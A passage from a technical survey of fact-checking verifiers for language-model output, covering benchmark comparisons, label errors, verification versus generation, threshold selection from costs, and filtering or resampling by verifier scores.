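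Searching for evidence adds another source of error. MiniCheck's rule accepts a sentence if at least one of the retrieved documents supports it. Suppose a verifier wrongly finds support in 5% of documents that provide none. If its errors are independent and it checks each unsupported sentence against five such documents, it will accept 23% of those sentences (1 − 0.95⁵). Retrieving more documents makes finding the right evidence more likely, but it also makes the verifier accept more false claims.

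### Later evidence-based verifiers

Bai and colleagues used a method of planting errors to produce 15,660 training samples, then trained two 8-billion-parameter checkers on them. For each sentence of a claim, these models write the evidence, the type of error, a justification and a correction. The table gives their macro-F1 on six outside benchmarks, where the only task is to judge whether the document supports the claim. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

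| Checker | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9 |
| o3 | 84.8 |
| InFi-Checker, based on Qwen3-8B | 83.7 |
| MiniCheck | 81.4 |
| InFi-Checker, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 72.5 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11 points, to 2.2 points below GPT-5's. Llama trained on the same data scored lower than both Qwen3-8B and the older MiniCheck, so the choice of base model matters as much here as it did for Vera.

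The written analysis improves accuracy. On Bai and colleagues' own test of naming error types, the Llama version scored 90.9% with the full analysis and 20.6% without any. But writing the analysis takes time, and a program could not read 5–7% of the outputs because they did not follow the required format.

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on 14,304 examples made from financial documents. Language models created the examples by rewording claims, summarizing documents, inserting contradictions, removing evidence, changing figures and moving figures to the wrong year or company. The team kept an example only if two other language models agreed with its label.

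| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own | 67.3 | 86.4 | 85.0% |
| FinDVer | 59.7 | 70.5 | 58.4% |
| Fin-Fact | 53.1 | 60.7 | 47.4% |

The gain was 19 points on the test set from the same pipeline but only 11 and 8 points on the outside sets, where the trained model still rejected between 40% and just over half of the claims that the documents support. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, had an F1 of 90.4 on FISCAL's own test, higher than the specialist model.

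Rewording the claims was the most important step. Without it, F1 on FISCAL's own test was 66.9, no better than before training. This may be partly because removing it left too few supported examples relative to unsupported ones, since only rewording and summarizing are designed to produce supported examples. A developer who adapts a verifier to a new field should therefore vary the wording of supported claims as carefully as they vary the errors.

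### Label errors in fact-checking benchmarks

Differences of a few points between checkers mean little if the labels are unreliable. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They had four large language models judge every item. If at least one model disagreed with the label, language models ran three further checks on its reasoning. This left 344 items for people to inspect.

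Two annotators read each of these items. They found 117 with a wrong label and 159 that were ambiguous, which together make up 16% of the collection. The original label was clearly right and the language model wrong in only 68 cases. Some ambiguous items depend on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" are names for the same football club. Others depend on rounding, or on whether a document that gives only part of a person's name supports a claim with the full name.

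Seo and colleagues warn that the 16% does not apply to the full benchmarks, because they had already removed about two fifths of the original items as unverifiable or ambiguous and balanced the labels. The figure may be too low for their sample, because nobody inspected the items on which all four models agreed with the label.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking. The table shows the top five of nine models, with macro-F1 scores.

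| Model | Before | Rank before | After | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

With 1,590 items left, each score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so it is uncertain whether MiniCheck ranks above or below the last two models. Its fall behind o1 is too large to be due to chance, but the way items were selected for review may have contributed. People reviewed an item only if a large language model disagreed with its label, so every correction moved a label towards some large model's verdict. Other large models tend to make similar judgements, so they would benefit more from the corrections than MiniCheck would.

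The same selection probably explains why o1 scored 9.4 on the ambiguous items while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. These items are in the set because large models disagreed with their labels, so large models were bound to do badly on them.

Seo and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons had underestimated large models by giving them instructions but no examples. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised o1's score to 88.7, the best result. MiniCheck scored 81.2, about the same as a prompted Qwen2.5 32B. It did worst on CoverBench, which includes claims about complex financial tables (59.3 against o1's 75.1), and on Hover, where the evidence comes from several documents (74.9 against 85.3).

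To narrow this gap, they trained ClearCheck, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on 57,000 ANLI examples and 25,200 synthetic ones that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. It scored 83.8 overall, 66.0 on CoverBench and 81.0 on Hover. Training can therefore teach a model some of the missing reasoning, but a large prompted model still scored five points higher.

### What general language models know without evidence

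A general language model can judge a claim without a document if it has stored the relevant fact. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had already rated. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73.3% of the claims it judged, but it declined to judge 43%. These figures imply that it was right on about 42% of all claims and wrong on 15%. Llama 3.1 8B declined only 10% and was right on 63% of the rest, so it gave more correct verdicts (56% of all claims) but also more than twice as many wrong ones (33%). All five models are older than GPT-5, so the figures are out of date, but the comparison shows why accuracy should be reported together with the refusal rate.

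Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how such knowledge develops in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They trained two sizes of model from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences. At each stage, they tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether Hoibalbali, or some wrong answer, was the cure.

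All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, a model could recognize the right cure much more often than chance but could almost never name it. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not reveal this gap, so a developer has to test the two abilities separately.

The researchers then continued training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to generate the earlier facts collapsed quickly, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. A model may therefore still be useful for checking a fact it can no longer produce.

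In their last experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. When asked for the cure, the models soon gave only the new answer, but when asked to verify, they still accepted the old answer as well as the new one. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong. News reports have the same problem, since a report that a company has appointed a new chief executive seldom adds that earlier statements about the post are out of date. Vera could fail in the same way if a developer updated it with only new true statements. Adding the old statements with the label "incorrect" is an obvious remedy, but Davidson and colleagues did not test it.

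### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write more about some of these subjects than others. The researchers made each false statement by slightly altering a true one, for example by changing a score by up to ten points. The table shows results averaged over the three subjects, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

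| Model | Gave the right answer | Accepted true statements | Rejected false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

Scores are again higher on verification than on generation, but guessing alone scores 50% on verification and close to zero on generation. GPT 5.4 averaged 73% on true and false statements, only 23 points above guessing.

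All the models except Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted true statements more reliably than they rejected false ones. More reasoning did not solve this. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true statements but rejected only 61% of false ones, and the Mini version's rejection rate for false statements fell from 54% to 43% with more reasoning. Some models declined to produce facts they were unlikely to have learned, but none declined to verify one.

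A model with such error rates is a poor filter for text that is mostly true. If 95 of 100 statements were true, GPT 5.4 at low effort would, at its average error rates, flag 17 of the true statements and 3 of the 5 false ones, so about five in six of its warnings would be false alarms. Models perform much better on well-covered subjects, and both model families exceeded 90% accuracy on the share index.

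Comparing two candidate answers can help. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If these judgements are independent, a model shown one correct and one wrong score will accept only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases, it accepts both or neither, and the user knows to look for evidence.

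Asking a second model helps only to a limited extent, because two models' errors can overlap. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted a false basketball score in 17% of cases, 2.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

To look for outdated facts, the team used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They tested statements that gave a song's rank in one week when it had held that rank in a nearby week instead. The models rejected these statements less often than ones with a random song from the top ten, and the difference was largest for adjacent weeks. GPT 5.4 confused the given week with earlier weeks more often than with later ones, as one would expect if old facts persist. Gemini 3 Flash confused it with earlier and later weeks about equally. Since a later week's chart is not an outdated fact, Gemini's errors may just reflect poor recall of dates.

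### Generated errors and classification errors

Why might generating a fact be harder than recognizing it? Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical argument for base models, meaning models before post-training. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Their "Is-It-Valid" test consists half of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in error-free training data, and half of errors drawn evenly from E. The language model becomes a classifier by a simple rule, which labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

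err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong. The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it. It is small if the model is well calibrated at that threshold.

The bound follows from counting two kinds of mistake:

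- Suppose the classifier calls a share a of the errors valid. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least a.
- Suppose it calls a share b of the valid training text erroneous. That share of the training text is below the threshold, so at least b − δ of the model's own output is too. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest consists of errors.

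The first group of errors is above the threshold and the second is below it, so their probabilities add up to at least a + b − δ − |V|/|E|. Each kind of item makes up half the test, so err_iiv is (a + b)/2, which gives the bound.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier gets 10% of items wrong and δ is 0.01, at least 18% of the model's answers are errors (0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01).

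The bound works in one direction only, so it does not guarantee that a model that generates many errors will be good at spotting them. It also applies to a classifier built from the model's own text probabilities, not to a separately trained verifier like Vera. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative, although Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

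Finished products can avoid errors despite the bound. Post-training can change a model's calibration, and a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that confident errors persist because benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance.

The argument does help identify statements that need evidence. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A small scorer has the same problem, and more training in judging statements will not fix it.

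### Accuracy and price on bare statements

A limited search found no test of a small trained scorer against a current frontier model on the same statements without documents. Liu and colleagues (2023) compared Vera with GPT-4, but they recorded GPT-4's answers only as yes or no, so their comparison cannot settle the question. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports tests of 18 methods on three models. Methods that read a model's internal representations, as truth probes do, consistently beat methods based on its output probabilities. This result is useful to developers who can run an open model, but it does not show how a small scorer compares with the best commercial models.

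The closest evidence suggests that the frontier model would be more accurate. When given documents to check against, GPT-5 led the best InFi-Checker by two points, and o1 with worked examples led MiniCheck by more than seven. GPT-5 and o1 are older models, so current frontier models may lead by more. Documents also supply much of the knowledge that a small model lacks, so the larger model's broader knowledge should matter more without them. Vera is most likely to keep up on everyday commonsense statements, because its training covered them directly.

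Price favours small models that output only a score. The table converts published test costs to a price per 1,000 claims.

| Checker | Output | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | score | $0.02 |
| GPT-4, 2024 prices | verdict | $8 |
| InFi-Checker, Qwen3-8B | full analysis | $8 |
| o3 | full analysis | $24 |
| GPT-5 | full analysis | $46 |

The first two rows come from Tang and colleagues' test and the last three from Bai and colleagues' test. The second test used different documents and asked for much longer outputs, so costs are comparable only within each test. A short yes-or-no question without a document would cost far less than the figure for GPT-5.

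Vera has no published price. Another checker in the same test, an 11-billion-parameter model from the same T5 family, cost about $0.57 per 1,000 claims, including reading the documents. Vera is about half as large and reads only the statement, so it should cost less on the same hardware.

The systems also differ widely in speed. MiniCheck's $0.24 cost covered 18 minutes of computing at $0.80 an hour, during which it checked about 12 claims a second. InFi-Checker took 34–38 seconds per claim, and the commercial models took about 50. Those times are too slow for checking every sentence while a user waits, but acceptable for an editor checking ten claims in an article.

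### Choosing by type of statement

The recommendations below follow from this evidence and are starting points for a developer's own tests.

| Type of statement | Example | First choice | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday commonsense, in large numbers | A wet towel is heavier than a dry one. | Statement verifier | Test it on negated and reworded versions |
| Everyday commonsense, where each error is costly | A toddler can safely be left alone in a bath. | General language model, with a person reviewing doubtful cases | Ask for a probability and check its calibration |
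| Well-known, stable fact | Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia. | General language model | Include false versions in the test, to measure how often it accepts them |
| Obscure or arbitrary fact | A local politician was born on 3 May. | Evidence-based verifier with a search | Treat missing evidence as "unknown", not "false" |
| Fact that changes | A company has a new chief executive. | Evidence-based verifier with a dated source | Test whether the checker still accepts the old answer |
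| Claim about a supplied document | The report forecasts higher sales. | Small evidence-based verifier | Report the result as "supported", not "true" |
| Claim that combines several documents or tables | Profits grew faster than at either rival. | Large general model with the documents and worked examples | Have people check a sample of its verdicts |
| Claim in a specialist field | Net revenue fell in the third quarter. | Evidence-based verifier trained on that field | Test it on documents from outside the training pipeline |
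| Opinion, or a sentence with missing context | He was the better singer. | None | Use a scope guard to reject it |

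## Filtering what a language model writes

Language models produce far more text than people can check, so a cheap verifier is useful even if it is often wrong. Filtering with one takes five steps:

1. Split the text into self-contained statements.
2. Set aside the statements that are out of scope.
3. Score the rest.
4. Compare each score with one or two thresholds.
5. Keep the statement, drop it, flag it for the reader or send it to a person.

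Suppose a chatbot replies: "Wool shrinks in hot water. A wash at 90 °C is therefore safe for a wool jumper. It dries more slowly than a polyester one. Mine came out well. The Woolmark logo dates from 1964." The table applies the steps to this reply with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9. The scores are invented.

| Statement after splitting | In scope? | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool shrinks in hot water. | yes | 0.95 | keep |
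| A wash at 90 °C is safe for a wool jumper. | yes | 0.08 | drop or flag |
| A wool jumper dries more slowly than a polyester one. | yes | 0.62 | send to a person |
| Mine came out well. | no, context missing | – | mark as unchecked |
| The Woolmark logo dates from 1964. | no, encyclopaedic | – | send to an evidence-based verifier |

Splitting a text into separate claims can lose context. Someone, or more often a language model, has to replace each pronoun with what it refers to, such as "It" with "A wool jumper", and a wrong guess changes the claim. Careless splitting also removes conditions and attributions. If "Some people think that cold air causes colds" becomes "Cold air causes colds", the filter rejects a claim that the text never made.

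True claims can also mislead when they appear together. "Bleach removes stains" and "Vinegar removes stains" are both true, but a reply that recommends one after the other could lead someone to mix them, which releases chlorine gas. A filter that scores each sentence alone would pass both. Scoring whole paragraphs might catch some of these cases, but Liu and colleagues caution that they did not train Vera to handle very long or compositional input.

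Setting statements aside leaves them unchecked, so the tool should show which ones it skipped. A score comes without a reason, so a reviewer has to work out what might be wrong. Dropping a sentence can break an argument, because the next sentence may depend on it. Collections of separate facts avoid this last problem, and most published tests of Vera as a filter use them.

### Filtering knowledge for a question-answering model

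In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3 or Rainier, a model trained to write helpful knowledge, writes several statements relevant to a commonsense question. A second model, UnifiedQA-large, reads them before answering. False statements can mislead it, so Vera first removes any statement it scores at 0.5 or less. The table gives average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

| Source of statements | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain from filtering |
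|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.45% | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 67.44% | 70.67% | 3.23 points |
| Rainier | 61.78% | 64.88% | 3.10 points |

Liu and colleagues measure the usefulness of generated statements by how much they improve results over answering without any statements. They report that filtering raised this improvement from 6.99 to 10.22 points for GPT-3's statements (46%) and from 1.33 to 4.43 points for Rainier's (233%). The filter added about three points in both cases, and Rainier's percentage is larger only because its statements helped so little before filtering.

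Accuracy rose on all ten benchmarks, but the average gives small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. With GPT-3's statements, over two fifths of the average gain comes from the two AI2 Science sets, which have only 248 questions between them and where filtering added 17 correct answers. Weighting every question equally reduces the gain from 3.2 points to about 2.0.

Vera's training data also included other questions from all ten benchmarks, so it may have favoured statements that pointed to the right answer as well as removing false ones. Vera averages 84.2% on these benchmarks when it ranks the answer choices directly, almost 14 points more than the best filtered result. The experiment is therefore evidence that filtering helps a weaker model, but ranking the choices with Vera works better if only the answers are needed.

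Liu, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with their own verifier, CCSG, on five of the benchmarks. GPT-3's statements gave an average accuracy of 66.59% unfiltered, 68.66% with Vera's filter and 70.60% with CCSG's. More than half of CCSG's lead over Vera came from CommonsenseQA, and Vera was better on Physical IQA.

### Filtering collections of facts

Accuracy on questions shows only indirectly how well a model filters. Liu and colleagues also measured how well Vera separates true from false statements in the three machine-written sets from their calibration test. On the two sets it had partly trained on, Vera outperformed every other model they tested and beat the I2D2 critic by two points of AUROC on the data that critic was built for. On the unfamiliar set, written by Rainier, Vera only matched Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5.

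Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger check in *CANDLE*, which used language models to expand a knowledge base about everyday events. ChatGPT generalized part of an event, for example from "enjoys exercising in the gym" to "healthy lifestyle", and LLaMA 2 then supplied a new instance, such as "go on a balanced diet". The consequences recorded for the old event may not hold for the new one, so Vera scored all 6.18 million results. Four experts judged a random sample of 3,000, and a statement counted as acceptable only if all four found it plausible. The table's last two columns are calculated from the others.

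| Threshold | Statements kept | Acceptable | Share of acceptable statements kept | Share of unacceptable statements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 million | 77.9% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4.18 million | 84.4% | 73% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 3.10 million | 89.1% | 57% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 2.21 million | 94.5% | 43% | 91% |

The filter clearly works, but it also discards many acceptable statements. About 64% of the statements scoring below 0.5 were acceptable, so a low score on this material did not mean a statement was probably false. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 for their later experiments. That suits a project that can easily generate millions more statements, but the same threshold would delete more than half of the acceptable sentences in a chatbot's reply.

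In *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) filtered an existing knowledge base, Atomic2020, before combining its entries into harder questions. Errors accumulate in such combinations. If 10% of entries are wrong, a question built from three has a 27% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9³). Many entries, such as "PersonX gets tired of it", also lack context, which makes them hard for people to label consistently.

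With a threshold of 0.5, Vera removed about 10% of the entries. This is close to the error rate that Fang and colleagues cite for an earlier version of the knowledge base, but Vera did not necessarily remove the entries that were wrong. It was also a poor choice for finding mistakes in Atomic2020 because it had trained on that knowledge base with the original entries labelled correct. The filter still helped. Without it, the trained model's answers scored 42.3 instead of 46.3 on BERTScore, which measures how close they are in meaning to the reference answers.

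The way people check a filter determines which mistakes they can find. *ConKE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used Vera with a threshold of 0.5 to find implausible commonsense knowledge in language models, then edited the models to correct it. It used Vera again to measure the improvement, so any systematic error in Vera's scores affected both steps. Two experts also reviewed 200 outputs, but only ones that had passed the filter, so their review could reveal false statements that got through but not true ones that the filter rejected. Wang and colleagues sampled before filtering and could estimate both kinds of mistake.

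Some recent projects use a general language model as the filter. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate each generated sentence from 1 to 10 and discards those rated below 4. The rating combines plausibility, grammar and the use of required concepts, so a discarded sentence may be true but badly written. A combined rating is reasonable for filtering training data but unsuitable for a tool that reports factual errors.

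### The ChatGPT error test

Liu and colleagues' test on ChatGPT is closer to checking a chatbot's replies. Vera caught 20 of 27 ChatGPT errors that people had posted online and wrongly flagged 2 of the 27 corrected versions, for a recall of 74% and a precision of 91%. The false alarms were the "It is impossible" statements about eclipses and triangles. Both are among the nine pairs that Liu and colleagues print, as are two of the seven missed errors, so the other five missed errors must be in the 18 unprinted pairs.

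With 27 errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 55% to 87%. The false alarm rate is 7.4% (2 of 27), with an interval of about 2% to 23%.

These intervals account for chance but not for how the errors were chosen. Somebody had noticed each error and thought it worth posting, as with the claim that 70 is a smaller number than 58. Errors that readers overlook are probably subtler, so recall on a random sample of ChatGPT's errors could have been lower. A filter is most needed for those overlooked errors. The corrected statements are not typical of correct text either, because each is a slight variation on a mistake, so Vera might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary sentences.

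### False alarms when errors are rare

Half of the statements in this test were wrong, but a language model usually gets far fewer wrong. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to sets of 1,000 statements that contain different numbers of errors.

| Wrong statements | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Error rate of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 370 | 37 | 91% | 22% |
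| 200 | 148 | 59 | 71% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 37 | 70 | 34% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 7 | 73 | 9% | 0.3% |

With 50 wrong statements, only about a third of the flags are right, because there are 19 correct statements for every wrong one. Yet the filter lowers the error rate from 5% to about 1.5% in the text that passes. Whether it is worth using depends on what happens to flagged statements. A project that collects facts can delete all 107 and lose little, even though 70 of them are correct. A reader who sees 107 warnings, two thirds of them unfounded, will probably start to ignore them.

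These results depend heavily on the false-alarm rate, which the test measured poorly. In the row with 50 wrong statements, about two thirds of the flags would be right if the true rate were 2%, but only about one in seven if it were 23%. A developer should therefore measure this rate on several hundred correct statements from the text to be filtered, which are easy to find because most of the text is correct.

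### Choosing a threshold from costs

A threshold of 0.5 treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, if the scores are calibrated for the text. Suppose that letting a false statement through costs A, and dropping a correct one costs B. If a statement has probability p of being correct, keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and dropping it has an expected cost of pB. Dropping is cheaper when

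p < A / (A + B)

The threshold is 0.9 if keeping a false statement does nine times as much harm as discarding a correct one, and 0.5 if both do equal harm.

The formula works only with a probability calibrated for the text being filtered. If the verifier was calibrated on equal numbers of true and false statements, its probability must first be corrected for the share of true statements in that text. When 95% of statements are true, the correction multiplies the odds of being correct by 19. A threshold of 0.5 on the uncorrected probability is therefore right only if a false statement is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 7 times as bad, the uncorrected threshold should be about 0.27.

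The nine printed ChatGPT pairs illustrate the trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 catches seven of the nine errors but raises two false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 avoids both false alarms and misses only one more error, the claim that a cube has eight faces, which scored 0.46. That would be worthwhile in text that is mostly correct. But these pairs are only a third of the test, and a threshold chosen on nine pairs may not work on others.

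When the harm from each kind of mistake is hard to quantify, a developer can instead limit the error rate among statements that pass, for example to 2%. They then label a random sample, try several thresholds on it and choose the lowest that meets the limit. They should check that threshold on a second sample, because it may have met the limit on the first by chance.

### When to pay for a better check

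A person or a search for evidence can settle doubtful cases, but each check takes time or money. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out when a check is worthwhile. They assume that the verifier is calibrated and the check is always right. The best policy then accepts statements that score above an upper threshold, rejects those that score below a lower one and sends the rest for checking.

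The thresholds follow from comparing three costs. Suppose checking a statement costs $0.50, letting a false statement through costs $10, and dropping a correct statement costs $1. The table gives the expected cost of each action.

| Probability of being correct | Keep | Drop | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $0.50 | drop |
| 0.70 | $3.00 | $0.70 | $0.50 | check |
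| 0.97 | $0.30 | $0.97 | $0.50 | keep |

If a check costs C, keeping a statement is cheaper than checking it when p is above 1 − C/A (here 0.95), and dropping it is cheaper than checking it when p is below C/B (here 0.50). Between these thresholds, checking is cheapest. If a check cost $0.95, the threshold for dropping would be 0.95, which is above the threshold for keeping, 0.905. No statement would then be worth checking, and the single threshold A/(A + B), about 0.91, would apply.

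Calibration is not enough, because a calibrated verifier could give every statement the same score, and the policy would then have to treat them all alike. Kiyani and colleagues call the other necessary property sharpness, which means many scores are close to 0 or 1. A sharp verifier gives few statements intermediate scores, so few need a resource-intensive check.

People can also misjudge the middle cases. Baghel and colleagues compared language models' labels with the majority of human labels on a four-point scale. The labels matched on 90% of clearly plausible sentences and 93% of clearly implausible ones, but on only 30% of somewhat plausible sentences and 53% of somewhat implausible ones. The disagreements were concentrated in sentences that the human annotators had also found hard. A developer who sends statements with middling scores to a single reviewer may therefore get unreliable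 verdicts. Using several reviewers would help, but each check would cost more, so a narrower range of scores would be worth sending for review.

### Adjusting the thresholds during use

In practice, the verifier may be miscalibrated and the text may change from week to week. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results come in. The developer sets a target, such as accepting at most 15% of false responses. The algorithm checks every response in the middle band and a random fraction of those it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these random checks, it might accept false responses indefinitely without detecting the errors.

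Each false response that a check reveals moves the upper threshold. Suppose the audit rate is 10% and the basic step is 0.01. A false response that the algorithm was about to accept raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.85 / 0.10 = 0.085. The algorithm divides by 0.10 because it audits only one in ten of the responses it would accept. A false response in the middle band lowers the threshold by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. On average, these movements balance when the algorithm accepts 15% of false responses. The lower threshold works the same way for correct responses that the algorithm rejects.

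Kiyani and colleagues tested this on small Sudoku puzzles, which a language model filled in one digit at a time. They set the same target for both kinds of mistake.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Costly checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Target of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Target of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Target of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Check every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

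The first 1.24 checks per puzzle added 5.4 points, while going from 2.87 checks to 5.32 added only 1.1. The algorithm saved less checking on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, because the low-compute scores were less decisive. There it solved 60% with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks.

The algorithm's error rates provably stay near their targets for any stream of text and any verifier, but the guaranteed margin is wide on short streams. With the audit rate and step size above and 1,000 false responses, the error rate could exceed its target by up to about 43 percentage points (at 95% confidence) and still be within the guarantee. Reducing this margin to five points would take roughly 40,000 false responses, or 800,000 statements if 5% are false. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole stream, so the filter could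 be much less reliable on one topic than on another.

A later test suggests that this margin matters. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) ran the algorithm on streams of a few hundred problems, with up to five candidate answers each. They tested two small language models separately as verifiers, with both targets set to 20%. Across four datasets, the algorithm accepted between 26% and 84% of the wrong answers. On MATH, the small models gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so their scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

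Hajihashemi and Shen's own method chooses between the two verifiers for each answer and learns from the costly checks which one to prefer. It also combines the verifier's score with the share of the other candidate answers that agree. The table gives results on MATH, counting each costly check as 1 unit of cost.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Answers checked | Average cost per answer |
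|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller verifier only | 77% | 8% | 27% | 0.37 |
| Larger verifier only | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0.34 |
| Both, with agreement | 16% | 19% | 20% | 0.31 |

The combined method met both targets on all four datasets at the lowest cost. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute this to several changes together, so it is unclear how much switching verifiers and using agreement each contributed. The costly check on MATH was another language model, GPT-4o, whose mistakes counted as correct verdicts.

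A filter for commonsense statements could use the same design, with Vera as one of the cheap verifiers and a person as the costly check. At the costs in this test, using the costly check on every answer would be about three times as expensive as the combined method. The saving would be larger with a person, because a human check costs far more than ten times as much as one run of a small model.

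## Selecting or training outputs by the verifier's score

A filter scores text that a language model has already written, and the scores do not influence what the model writes. Many systems go further by drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one, submitting the highest-scoring of several answers, or training the language model (here called the generator) to write text that scores well. All three methods favour true statements, but they also favour false statements that the verifier scores highly. The process becomes partly a search for the verifier's mistakes, so an error rate measured on ordinary text can be badly misleading.

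### Resampling until the verifier accepts

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. A single try yields an accepted right answer with probability pa and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)b. After a rejection, the next try starts from the same probabilities. Whenever the verifier does accept an answer, the probability that it is right is therefore

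pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The number of tries does not appear in this formula, so more tries cannot make an accepted answer more likely to be right. With p = 0.6 and Vera's acceptance rates for the corrections of ChatGPT's errors (a = 25/27) and for the errors themselves (b = 7/27), pa is 0.556 and (1 − p)b is 0.104, so an accepted answer is right about 84% of the time.

More tries only make the verifier more likely to accept something. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) multiplies the limit by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where N is the number of tries and s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance of acceptance on one try. The table applies this formula to the example.

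| Tries allowed | At least one right answer written | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55.6% | 10.4% | 34.1% |
| 2 | 84% | 74.5% | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 80.9% | 15.1% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 83.9% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 84.3% | 15.7% | 0% |

If the system gets only one try, it submits fewer correct answers with a verifier than without one (55.6% against 60%), because the verifier rejects some correct answers and the system can't try again. Iyengar found the same with software agents, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

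The limit depends mostly on b. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the limit would rise by only one point, to 85%. Reaching 95% would require cutting b from 26% to about 7%. A resampling system can usually use a stricter threshold than a filter on a chatbot's reply, because if it rejects a right answer, it only has to try again.

The calculation also assumes that all questions are equally hard. If p is instead 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half, the average is still 0.6, but the limit is 97% on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones, or 79% overall. Hard questions also need more tries, so answers accepted later are less likely to be right. Answers accepted on the first try are right 84% of the time, compared with 72% on the second and 65% on the third. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth submitting only when it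 is at least 67% likely to be right, so the system should stop after two tries even if computing is free.

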